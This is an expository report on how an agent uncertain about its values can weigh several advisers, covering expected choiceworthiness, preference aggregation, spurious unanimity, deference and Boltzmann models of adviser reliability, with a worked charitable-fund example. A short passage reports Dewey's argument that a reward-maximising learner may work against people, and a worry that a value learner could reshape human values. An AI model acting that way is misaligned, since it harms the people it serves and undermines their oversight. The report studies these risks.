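# How an agent that is uncertain about its values can combine the judgements of several advisers

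## The problem, its parts and a worked example

An agent is uncertain about its values when it does not know how good the possible results of its actions would be, even if it knows what those results are. The agent may be a person, a committee or a computer program. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about the nets, but she still may not know whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

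An agent can be uncertain in this way even if there are no objective moral facts. An online essay, *Value uncertainty*, applies much of the philosophers' work to people who reject such facts but are unsure what they themselves value, or what they would value if they knew more. A program that manages other people's money is in a similar position, because it may be wrong about what its owners want whether or not moral facts exist.

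The natural remedy for uncertainty about values is to ask someone, but an agent that asks only one source takes on all of that source's mistakes and has nothing to check them against. Builders of machine-learning systems have often ignored this. In reward learning, a program infers what to aim at from human feedback, usually people's choices between pairs of alternatives, and most systems treat the feedback as if it all came from one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points to three projects that made this assumption even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The people who give feedback differ in expertise and attentiveness, and the best informed cost more and are harder to find. Moral theories disagree too, and an agent that follows only one of them acts with a confidence in it that few philosophers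 have.

### Advisers, reports and credences

An adviser here is any source that gives the agent judgements about what is valuable, whether a person, a reward function learned from data, or a moral theory. Researchers call advisers teachers, principals, experts or theories, depending on the field. Freedman and colleagues use "teachers", as does *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), in which each teacher has a known chance of preferring the less valuable of two items.

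A report is whatever the adviser supplies, which may be a set of scores, a ranking, a choice between two options, or a bare verdict such as "forbidden". These forms carry different amounts of information. For example, a ranking can place the clinic above the school, but it doesn't show how much better the adviser considers it.

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. When the agent receives these numbers step by step as it acts, the function is usually called a reward function. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) sets out the standard way of finding the numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the person would be equally happy with that outcome for certain and with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.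 The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying every number by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the person's preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. So a utility function fixes how one person's outcomes compare with each other, but it has no natural unit that a second person must share.

Credence is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a given adviser or utility function is right. It differs from reliability, which is how closely an adviser's reports match the values they are meant to report. For example, a careless adviser may hold the right values but misreport them half the time.

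### Expected utility with several utility functions

Under the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a well-known example. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs.

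Jill is unsure about facts. To cover uncertainty about values, the agent averages over candidate utility functions as well. Write *c*ᵢ for its credence in utility function *u*ᵢ, and *P*(*o* | *a*) for the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*. The value of the action is then

EU(*a*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) *u*ᵢ(*o*).

The inner sum is the ordinary calculation, done as if *u*ᵢ were correct, and the outer sum averages the results. Philosophers call the corresponding quantity expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Unlike Jill's arithmetic, the formula adds numbers from different utility functions, and the definition of a utility function doesn't guarantee that those numbers share a unit.

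### Decisions that unfold over time

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states the world may be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a reward of 10 two years from now counts as 8.1 today. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a charitable fund, the state might be the money it has left and the projects it has already built. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it may reach, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

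In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state, keeps a probability for each state it might be in, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The hidden part can be the reward function itself, and asking for advice is then one of the agent's possible actions, which uses up a turn and has an uncertain benefit. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that hands out fruit. An apple is worth 8 and a banana 2, but the agent sees only the fruit, not its value. After trying one of each, it gives up a turn to ask an expert which is better, is told "apples", and goes for apples from then on. Suppose instead that it began with credence 0.5 that apples are better and asked somebody who is right four times in five. The answer "apples" would raise its credence to 0.8,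 and it would have to decide whether a second question was worth another lost turn.

### Where the idea came from

The problem is older than decision theory. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Modern work on the problem began in economics, moral philosophy and artificial intelligence, with little contact between the three for a long time.

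In "Adaptive Utility" (1975), Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot model people who learn their own tastes by experience and meanwhile act on an expected utility function. Houlding observes that they did not ask what it means to compare candidate utility functions when each can be rescaled freely.

In philosophy, Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) brought sustained attention to the question. Lockhart's main principle was that people should do what they are most confident is permissible. For cases where rightness comes in degrees, he amended it to say that they should maximise expected rightness. Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and then MacAskill and his co-authors developed the idea of taking expectations over moral theories.

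Some philosophers reject this project because they think what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on their beliefs about those principles. In his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Brian Weatherson imagines Jane, who is going to visit a sick friend when a fellow passenger convinces her that morality requires her to visit the neediest patient in the hospital instead. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. Weatherson suggests that if the passenger was wrong, Jane deserves no criticism, because she did the right thing out of care for her friend. He thinks a wish to do the right thing "whatever it turns out to be" would make her a worse person. The usual reply is that nobody can simply consult the true principles, so people have to act on uncertain beliefs about them, and that doing what one believes to be right has some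 merit. Weatherson's objection is also much weaker when the agent acts for others. Unlike Jane, an agent spending a fund's money is doing a job, and part of that job is to find out what the money is for.

The third root is a proposal by Daniel Dewey. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that a reinforcement learner, a program that acts so as to maximise the reward it expects to receive, will often work against people, because its goal is reward and theirs is not. He proposed to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution over them. Let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let *P*(*U* | *h*) be the probability that *U* is the right utility function given that history. The agent values the history at

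V(*h*) = Σ_U *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*),

and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected V over the histories that might follow. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the beliefs about value that it would hold at the end of that future. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains this with a drone delivering a sandwich, which has to weigh its actions by the utility function it will have after acting. An agent of this kind has a reason to seek evidence about values before it commits itself.

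Dewey's method applies to any initially unknown utility function, provided the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The formula takes *P*(*U* | *h*) as given, but working it out is nearly the whole problem when advisers contradict one another. joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, in *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on the approach, also worry that human values can change and that the agent could be what changes them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that a designer might also model the learner as a succession of agents rather than as one agent with a shifting probability distribution.

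Uncertainty about values changes an agent's behaviour only if some report or observation could still reduce it. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a motive to study history. Now suppose the value of cake depends instead on a fair coin that somebody flipped inside a sealed box and then blew up. If the agent can never learn how the coin fell, it will behave exactly like an agent with one fixed utility function, the average of the two.

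### A fund, three projects and three advisers

This report uses one example throughout. An agent must choose a project for a charitable fund that has enough money for only one: a clinic, a school or a wetland reserve. The agent knows what each project would deliver but not how much each is worth. Three advisers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have given it scores for the projects. The agent assumes that exactly one adviser is right, so its credences in the three sum to 1.

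| Adviser | Credence | Clinic | School | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Chloe | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The agent could follow the adviser it trusts most, Ana, and build the clinic. But it has credence 0.60 that Ana is wrong and that the clinic is the worst of the three projects.

It could instead pick the project most likely to be best. Ben and Chloe both rank the wetland first, so the wetland has a 0.60 probability of being best. But if Ana is right, the wetland is the worst choice, and the school is nearly as good as the clinic. Like Jill's drug A, the school may be the sensible option, though it is no adviser's first or last choice.

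Multiplying scores by credences and adding them up takes account of how strongly each adviser feels. The clinic gets 0.40 × 10 = 4, the school gets 3.2 + 2.1 + 10 = 15.3, and the wetland gets 3.5 + 25 = 28.5. The wetland wins, but 25 of its points come from Chloe, the adviser in whom the agent has the least credence, because she marks out of 100 and the others mark out of 10. If she had also marked out of 10, her scores would have been 0, 4 and 10, and the school would have won, with totals of 4 for the clinic, 6.3 for the school and 6.0 for the wetland.

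Chloe's marking out of 100 may be an accident of presentation, or she may mean it because she thinks far more is at stake in this decision than Ana or Ben does. If she means it, dividing her scores by ten discards the most important thing she had to say. Her choices among gambles cannot show which explanation is right, because she would accept the same gambles on either scale. On both, she is indifferent between the school for certain and a 40% chance of the wetland with a 60% chance of the clinic. The school's lead is also small. If 0.05 of credence moves from Ana to Chloe and everybody still marks out of 10, the wetland is ahead again, by 6.5 to 6.1.

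So each of the three projects has a respectable argument behind it, and the table alone cannot decide between them. A framework for combining advisers has to answer these questions:

1. What do Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about? If Ben merely expected fewer patients at the clinic than Ana does, counting patients could settle it. If he cares less about patients, it could not.
2. How far should the agent trust each adviser, and what could justify numbers such as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25?
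3. What would put Chloe's scores on the same scale as Ana's and Ben's?
4. Which rule should turn the scores and credences into a choice?
5. Should the agent use the advisers' reasons, and the details of the case in front of it, as well as their scores?
6. Whom should it ask for more advice, and when does another answer cost more than it is worth?
7. What changes when the fund makes a long series of grants, each of which affects the next?
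8. Should the advisers' weights change as the years go by, and in response to what?
9. What stops the agent from steering its advisers towards values that are easy to satisfy, and what stops Chloe from writing 1,000 next time?

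## Working out what the advisers disagree about

Ana scores the clinic 10 out of 10 and Ben scores it 0. What the agent should do depends on why they differ, and the agent can't tell that from the scores alone.

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) compares three couples. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. They disagree about a fact, so their opinions are evidence about whether it is open. Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel. No fact makes skiing better than snorkelling, so they need a fair arrangement. Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. This case is harder to classify. Emma and Fred may want the holiday equally, so their disagreement isn't about tastes, but they can't settle it by observation, as Alice and Bob could by going to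 the cinema.

### Noise, conflict and moral doubt

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all worked for the fund's founder, who has died, and each is trying to recall what the founder wanted. Their scores are then imperfect measurements of one set of values, which the agent should estimate much as a surveyor averages several readings. More advisers help as long as they make their mistakes independently, so an adviser who copies Ben's answers adds no information.

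Reward learning usually takes this view of the people who give it feedback. Its most common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. In this model, the probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. People choose at random when *β* = 0 and almost always choose the best option when *β* is large.

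Suppose instead that the three are donors who each gave a third of the money. There is no founder's will to recover, so the agent has to find a fair compromise, perhaps through a vote, bargaining or taking turns. A credence of 0.40 in Ana would mean nothing here, because she has a share of the decision and not a probability of being right. A fourth donor who copied her opinion from Ben would still matter, because she would have her own claim.

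The three advisers may instead represent rival moral theories. The agent should then hedge by weighing each theory by its credence and by how much is at stake if it is true. In Robinson's example, the agent gives credence 0.5 to Emma's view. If keeping the money would be very wrong on that view, and giving it away would be only a small mistake on Fred's, the couple should probably give it away. Unlike a donor, Fred's theory has no right to a turn next year.

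These readings can lead to different decisions from the same data. Suppose 100 residents choose between the wetland and the clinic, and 60 choose the wetland. With *β* = 1, the Boltzmann model fits these choices best if the wetland is better for everybody by ln(60/40), about 0.41. The 40 who chose the clinic have made a mistake, and the agent should build the wetland. But the same count could come from 60 people who mildly enjoy birds and 40 who have sick children, in which case the clinic may be the better choice. Asking the residents again would help to distinguish these cases. If the model were right, each resident would repeat their first answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas parents of sick children would hardly ever change theirs. Consistent answers would rule out random errors but not a consistent bias, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human errors, such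 as those caused by the framing of a question, are systematic. They also object that summing preferences across people overlooks how contested and plural human values are.

The opposite mistake is to compromise when the disagreement is about something the agent could find out. An agent that knows the cinema is closed, as Robinson says, need not send the couple to try the door just because Alice believes it is open. Similarly, an employee who misremembers the founder's wishes is not entitled to have the mistaken version partly carried out.

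Hedging and compromise are easier to confuse because they often recommend the same thing. Robinson compares somebody who thinks food should be both healthy and tasty with somebody who thinks only one of these matters but isn't sure which. Both people will choose meals that are healthy and tasty. Hedging and compromise give different recommendations when the credences are very unequal. If Ana's moral theory has credence 0.02, a hedging agent will mostly ignore it unless the theory implies that the stakes are enormous. But if Ana is a donor, she keeps her third however few people share her outlook.

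No neutral method exists for choosing between the readings. Robinson imagines people disagreeing about a seatbelt law, which some support because it saves lives and others reject because it limits freedom. The agent could be unsure about the law but sure that a vote is the right way to decide. But people may disagree about that too, and the designers have to start somewhere. Robinson proposes starting wherever moral risk is lowest, taking into account both the chance of acting wrongly and how much would be lost. Where the risk is lowest depends heavily on the evidence. A compromise based on guesses from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than an estimate based on the considered views of philosophers, and better data could reverse the order. The proposal is hard to apply because nobody can measure moral risk without some moral views. A charitable fund has an advantage over most agents,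 because its founding documents may show whether Ana is an employee or a donor.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

An adviser's verdict on a project depends on both what she values and what she expects to happen, so even a unanimous verdict can mislead. Suppose the fund could build a road into a remote valley, and the road might attract a mine. Adviser X wants the mine and thinks it will probably come, but would consider the road a waste without it. Adviser Y would hate the mine but thinks it unlikely, and likes the idea of a quiet road. In this example, their scores share a scale on which building nothing is worth 0.

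| | Chance of a mine | Road with mine | Road without mine | Expected value of road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Y | 20% | −2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of X and Y | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

X's total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and Y's is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so both approve of the road. Yet an agent that averages their beliefs and their values gets −0.5 and should build nothing. The averaged belief of 50% doesn't affect this result, because the averaged values are −0.5 whether the mine comes or not. If *p* is the chance of a mine, X approves only when *p* is above 2/3 and Y only when it is below 1/3. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so at least one of them approves of a road she would oppose if she knew the odds.

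Mongin (2016) named this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. In his example, a poor, traditional country considers building a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their way of life alone. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. He argues that preferences count for an outside observer only through the reasons behind them, and here the reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but that has to be shown on other grounds. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar example from voting, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each camp believes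 that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

These cases matter because the Pareto condition, that the agent should prefer whatever every adviser prefers, is the usual justification for adding up advisers' scores. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the argument in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the planner who acts for them, maximises expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

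*u*₀ = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + constant.

If the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is, the value the planner puts on a gamble can depend only on the expected utilities it gives to the others. Mixing two gambles half and half averages both those expected utilities and the planner's values, so the planner's value must be a weighted sum of the others' expected utilities, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. The theorem does not determine the weights.

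It also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. X and Y do not, and without that assumption the argument fails. Suppose the agent gives weight *w* to X's values and 1 − *w* to Y's, and sets the chance of a mine somewhere between their two estimates. It can then approve of the road only if one adviser gets more than 7/9 of the weight and its forecast leans towards that adviser's. Other projects on which X and Y agree would impose further restrictions. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979, and Mongin in a more general setting in 1995, that such restrictions can leave no room for compromise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises their results as showing that the Pareto condition leads to dictatorship when beliefs differ. In Mongin's version, the agent must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utility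 function. A stronger form of the condition, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, leads to contradiction. Mongin also shows that, in the standard theory, even a slight difference in probabilities generates infinitely many spurious agreements if the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

The conflict arises only when the advisers disagree about both facts and values. If only their values differ, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If only their beliefs differ, the same sort of condition leads to a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, as Crès, Gilboa and Vieille explain in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (2010). They suggest reading each weight as the probability that the expert has access to the truth, which is close to the fund's assumption that exactly one adviser is right. The problem is worse when advisers give ranges of probabilities.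 *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) contains an impossibility result for a version of the Pareto condition, and the result holds even when everyone shares the same range.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that the condition is too broad. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both think so, but they cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the condition only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities.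 The restricted condition therefore permits the calculation that gave −0.5 for the road. The theorem also allows the weights on beliefs to differ from the weights on values, so the agent could rely mainly on X for the forecast and mainly on Y for the values.

Averaging values looks sound under these assumptions, but averaging beliefs is more doubtful. In a counterexample from Mongin, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then report how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Somebody who drew white will answer 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white. Somebody who drew black will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the two answers together prove that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection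 to the restricted Pareto condition, which can force the planner to follow preferences that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information.

The agent should therefore ask its advisers to evaluate outcomes rather than actions. It should collect their evidence about the facts and make its own forecast. This is close to the position of economists in what Mongin calls the ex post school, who apply the Pareto condition to outcomes but not to uncertain prospects. He complains that they don't say where the planner's probabilities should come from. That is a gap in a theory of social choice, but it matters less to an agent with good forecasts of its own.

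In practice the fund would show all three advisers the same forecast before asking for scores. Suppose Ben gave the clinic 0 because he assumed it would never find any nurses. When the agent shows him signed contracts, he raises his score to 7, though his values haven't changed. With all scores out of 10, the clinic's total rises from 4 to 6.45, overtaking the school's 6.3. When the fund acts for many years, advisers with different forecasts might agree to let its weights shift towards whoever predicts best.

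Outcomes are never quite final. People value a working clinic partly for what they expect healthier patients to do later, so their scores still depend partly on their beliefs. Describing outcomes in more detail reduces this problem without removing it. Mongin goes further and thinks agreement can be spurious even when everyone knows all the consequences. In a second version of his example, the bridge is certain both to end the old way of life and to make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first result and sentimentalists only the second, but each group wants its own result enough to accept the other. This matters less for an agent that adds scores up. If both groups give the bridge a positive total, any weighted average of the totals is also positive, so the sum can't come out against the bridge as it did against the road.

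### Whether anyone deserves deference about values

Perhaps one adviser understands value so well that the agent should simply adopt her opinions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. To treat somebody as an expert is to match her probabilities: for any claim *H*,

*P*(*H* | the adviser has probabilities *P*′) = *P*′(*H*).

If the weather forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, yours becomes 60%. But suppose she says 5% and doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You should then treat her as what Elga calls a guru and use the probability she would have if she knew. If *X* is your extra information, the right-hand side becomes *P*′(*H* | *X*). Similarly, showing Ben the nurses' contracts before asking for his score lets him take that information into account.

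Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. You might also be wrong about who is a good forecaster. He argues that you should give an adviser's opinion the same weight as your own if you consider her exactly as good a judge as you are. Suppose you and a friend judge which horse won each of many races, and each time you disagree, you think you are 70% likely to be right. After many disagreements, you would be confident that your friend was the worse judge, even though you had never checked a result. The same argument applies to an agent with no moral opinions of its own. It cannot learn that Ana is wiser than Ben by always siding with Ana and treating each disagreement as Ben's mistake.

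Critics say this view would leave people with no convictions on any controversial question. Elga replies that you may rate somebody your equal in arithmetic but not on euthanasia. An agent that starts without moral views has no obvious basis for such ratings, and Elga does not offer a general way to judge an adviser's competence.

A sensible moral adviser will also doubt her own judgement, and Elga's definition of an expert cannot accommodate that. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* that once you suppose a certain set of opinions is the expert's, you are sure that it is, so you cannot match her opinion on that point if she is unsure. The usual repair is to adopt the opinions she would have if she were told she was the expert, which is a version of Elga's guru. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle is too weak. If there are two possibilities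 and a supposed expert always gives 80% to the false one, the principle still allows you to defer to her, even though you would be right more often by tossing a coin.

One proposal is that you defer to somebody when you would rather make any decision with her opinions than with your own. This is equivalent to requiring that, if all you learn is that her estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your estimate should be at least *t* too. It is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers the harder case of measures that score all her estimates at once.

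An agent can defer to an adviser on some subjects and not others. Dorst and colleagues would trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The fund might likewise defer to Ana about how much a patient gains from treatment and to Ben about which marshes are worth saving. But the fund has to decide how many marshes are worth one patient, and deferring in this way leaves that question open.

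### Checking a moral expert's credentials

A definition in terms of accuracy assumes that there is something to be accurate about and that some people can be more accurate than others. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* lists philosophers who deny that there is anything to know in morality, others who think nobody is better placed than anyone else to know it, and others who accept that moral experts may exist but doubt that ordinary people could recognise them. The last doubt is the most awkward for an agent that wants advice. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but it seems that an agent could check a moral adviser's judgements only if it already knew the right answers, in which case it wouldn't need the adviser.

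Many philosophers also dislike moral deference in itself, and *A plea for moral deference* lists some of their words for it, including "off-putting" and "fishy". Like Weatherson's objection, this dislike has less force against deference by an agent that acts for others.

One reply is that spotting a bad adviser takes much less skill than being a good one. Somebody who can't solve hard cases can still notice that an adviser contradicts herself, gets the facts wrong or defends obvious cruelty. Another reply is that the lives of people who took the advice can provide feedback. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethicists can be real experts who give substantive moral advice, and treats the lack of good feedback as the central obstacle to developing that expertise. A hospital could ask families a year later whether they regretted their decisions. But using regret as a test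 requires already assuming that it tracks moral error, and some right decisions leave people miserable. Cholbi makes the more general point that what counts as moral expertise depends on which moral theory is true. A utilitarian and a Kantian might look at the same records and identify different people as experts. Such checks can justify giving an adviser less weight, but they will seldom justify letting one adviser make the whole decision.

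### Idealised selves as advisers

The agent might avoid outside authorities by consulting better versions of the people it already serves. In an online essay, crazy88 and a co-author trace this idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls, Harsanyi and Peter Railton. The idea is roughly that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew all the facts and reasoned without error. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, doesn't really want to drink it. Philosophers speak of an ideal adviser rather than an ideal self because a fully informed version of you would have different needs from yours. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of you would already know, so it would have no wish to look up the time itself, but it would still advise you to.

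David Sobel objected in 1994 that there are many such advisers, not one. People's outlooks change, so an idealised Ana at thirty may recommend the school and an idealised Ana at sixty the wetland. Picking one seems arbitrary. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may spoil your judgement of another. An adviser who lived them all, with her memory wiped in between, might go mad when the memories came back. Or she might decide, being perfect herself, that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

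The essay proposes simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade. It concedes that this may be a poor definition of what is good for Ana, but it could still be useful evidence, which is what an agent needs. The essay also concedes that somebody would have to decide which versions to include, and that no version would have lived every life under discussion. The worry about contempt for one's ordinary self also remains. Even one person's idealised selves might not score on a common scale, since comparing the numbers Ana assigns at thirty and at sixty raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's with Chloe's.

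## Estimating how far to trust each adviser

If no adviser deserves complete deference, the agent has to weigh all of them. When the advisers are all trying to report the same values, as the founder's three employees are, the agent can treat each report as evidence and combine the reports with Bayes' rule.

### From reports to beliefs

The agent begins with a prior, which gives a credence to each utility function it considers possible. It also needs a model of each adviser: the probability that she would report what she did if a given utility function were correct. If the reports are *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the agent's new credence in a utility function *u*, known as its posterior, is

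*P*(*u* | *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) ∝ *P*(*u*) × *P*(*r*₁ | *u*) × … × *P*(*r*ₙ | *u*),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Under the Boltzmann model, an adviser with reliability parameter *β* picks option *a* over option *b* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))).

Suppose either the clinic or the school is better by 1, and the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. An adviser with *β* = 2 picks the clinic. She would do this with probability 0.88 if the clinic were better and 0.12 if it were worse, so her report multiplies the odds on the clinic by e², about 7.4. An adviser with *β* = 0.5 picks the school, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.5, about 0.61. The odds on the clinic go from even to about 4.5 to 1, and the agent's credence that it is better rises to about 0.82.

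Each report moves the logarithm of the odds by *β* times the difference in utility, so *β* works as the weight of a vote. Four advisers with *β* = 0.5 balance one opposing adviser with *β* = 2. If the agent doubled every utility and halved every *β*, it would predict the same choices, so it must fix a unit of utility before it can infer an adviser's reliability from choices alone.

An adviser's mistakes can help an agent learn how much better one item is than another. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* points out that a perfectly rational teacher always picks the better of two items, however close they are, so its choices never show the size of the difference. A teacher with *β* = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1 and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The same paper proves that an agent will converge on the true reward function if it asks random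 questions indefinitely and every teacher follows the Boltzmann model with a positive, finite *β*. The agent must also know each *β* in advance, which is a strong assumption.

### Advisers who share a source

Multiplying the reports' probabilities is valid only if the advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three advisers, each with *β* = 1, pick the clinic. If they judged independently, their reports multiply the odds by e³, about 20, and the agent's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But if all three are repeating one newsletter, whose author also has *β* = 1, the agent has only one opinion to go on and its credence should be 0.73. Partial copying gives a credence in between, such as about 0.83 if the second and third advisers each had an even chance of copying the first and otherwise judged for themselves.

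Researchers often assume independence without testing it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals by multiplying one term for each kind of feedback. This assumes that the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed. The assumption may fail for people who trained in the same profession, or for reward functions learned from overlapping data. The agent should therefore find out how its advisers reached their opinions and count opinions with a common origin only once.

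### The cost of overrating an adviser

When the agent is unsure of *β*, it should guess low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves three results that explain why. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best fits to her choices whatever *β* the agent assumes, so a low guess does little harm. The higher the assumed *β*, the more the agent concentrates its belief on a few reward functions. If the person chooses wrongly, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed *β* rises.

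For example, suppose the school is better by 1 but an adviser picks the clinic by mistake. An agent that started at even odds and assumed *β* = 0.5 would have a credence of 0.38 in the school. An agent that assumed *β* = 5 would have a credence of 0.007, and would need five correct answers from advisers with *β* = 1 to get back to even odds.

Ghosal and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *β*. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback as if that were the person's goal, and choose the *β* that makes the answers most probable. In their simulations, 20 answers were enough. When the feedback was poor, the fitted value led to much better inferences than the common default of *β* = 1, and did about as well as the true value. Fitting helped even when people's errors were systematic and did not follow the Boltzmann model.

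The fund could test Ben in this way by inventing a founder with stated values and giving him 20 choices in which one option is better by 1. If he gets 16 right, the best estimate of his *β* is ln(16/4), about 1.4. But the test measures only how carefully Ben applies values he is given. He could get all 20 right and still misremember what the real founder wanted.

A single *β* also gives Ben the same reliability on every subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, calls this a limitation of the usual model, because the same person may judge some kinds of question well and others badly. Some newer models let reliability vary with the situation.

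### Learning trust without an answer key

Nobody can normally supply a list of correct answers about values, but agreement between advisers can partly replace one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer many yes-or-no questions, adviser *i* has a fixed probability *p*ᵢ of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Two advisers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *A*ᵢⱼ satisfies

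2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1).

Three advisers give three such equations with three unknowns, so the agent can work out how often each adviser is right without checking any answers. For example, if Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%, then Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 60%.

However, the advisers would agree at the same rates if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Chloe 40%. The agent cannot tell from agreement alone whether its advisers are mostly right or mostly wrong, so it has to assume that most of them do better than chance.

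A shared source distorts the estimates even more. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Chloe both repeat a newsletter that is right 60% of the time. Ben and Chloe then always agree, and each agrees with Ana on 58% of the questions. The equations would put Ben's and Chloe's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%.

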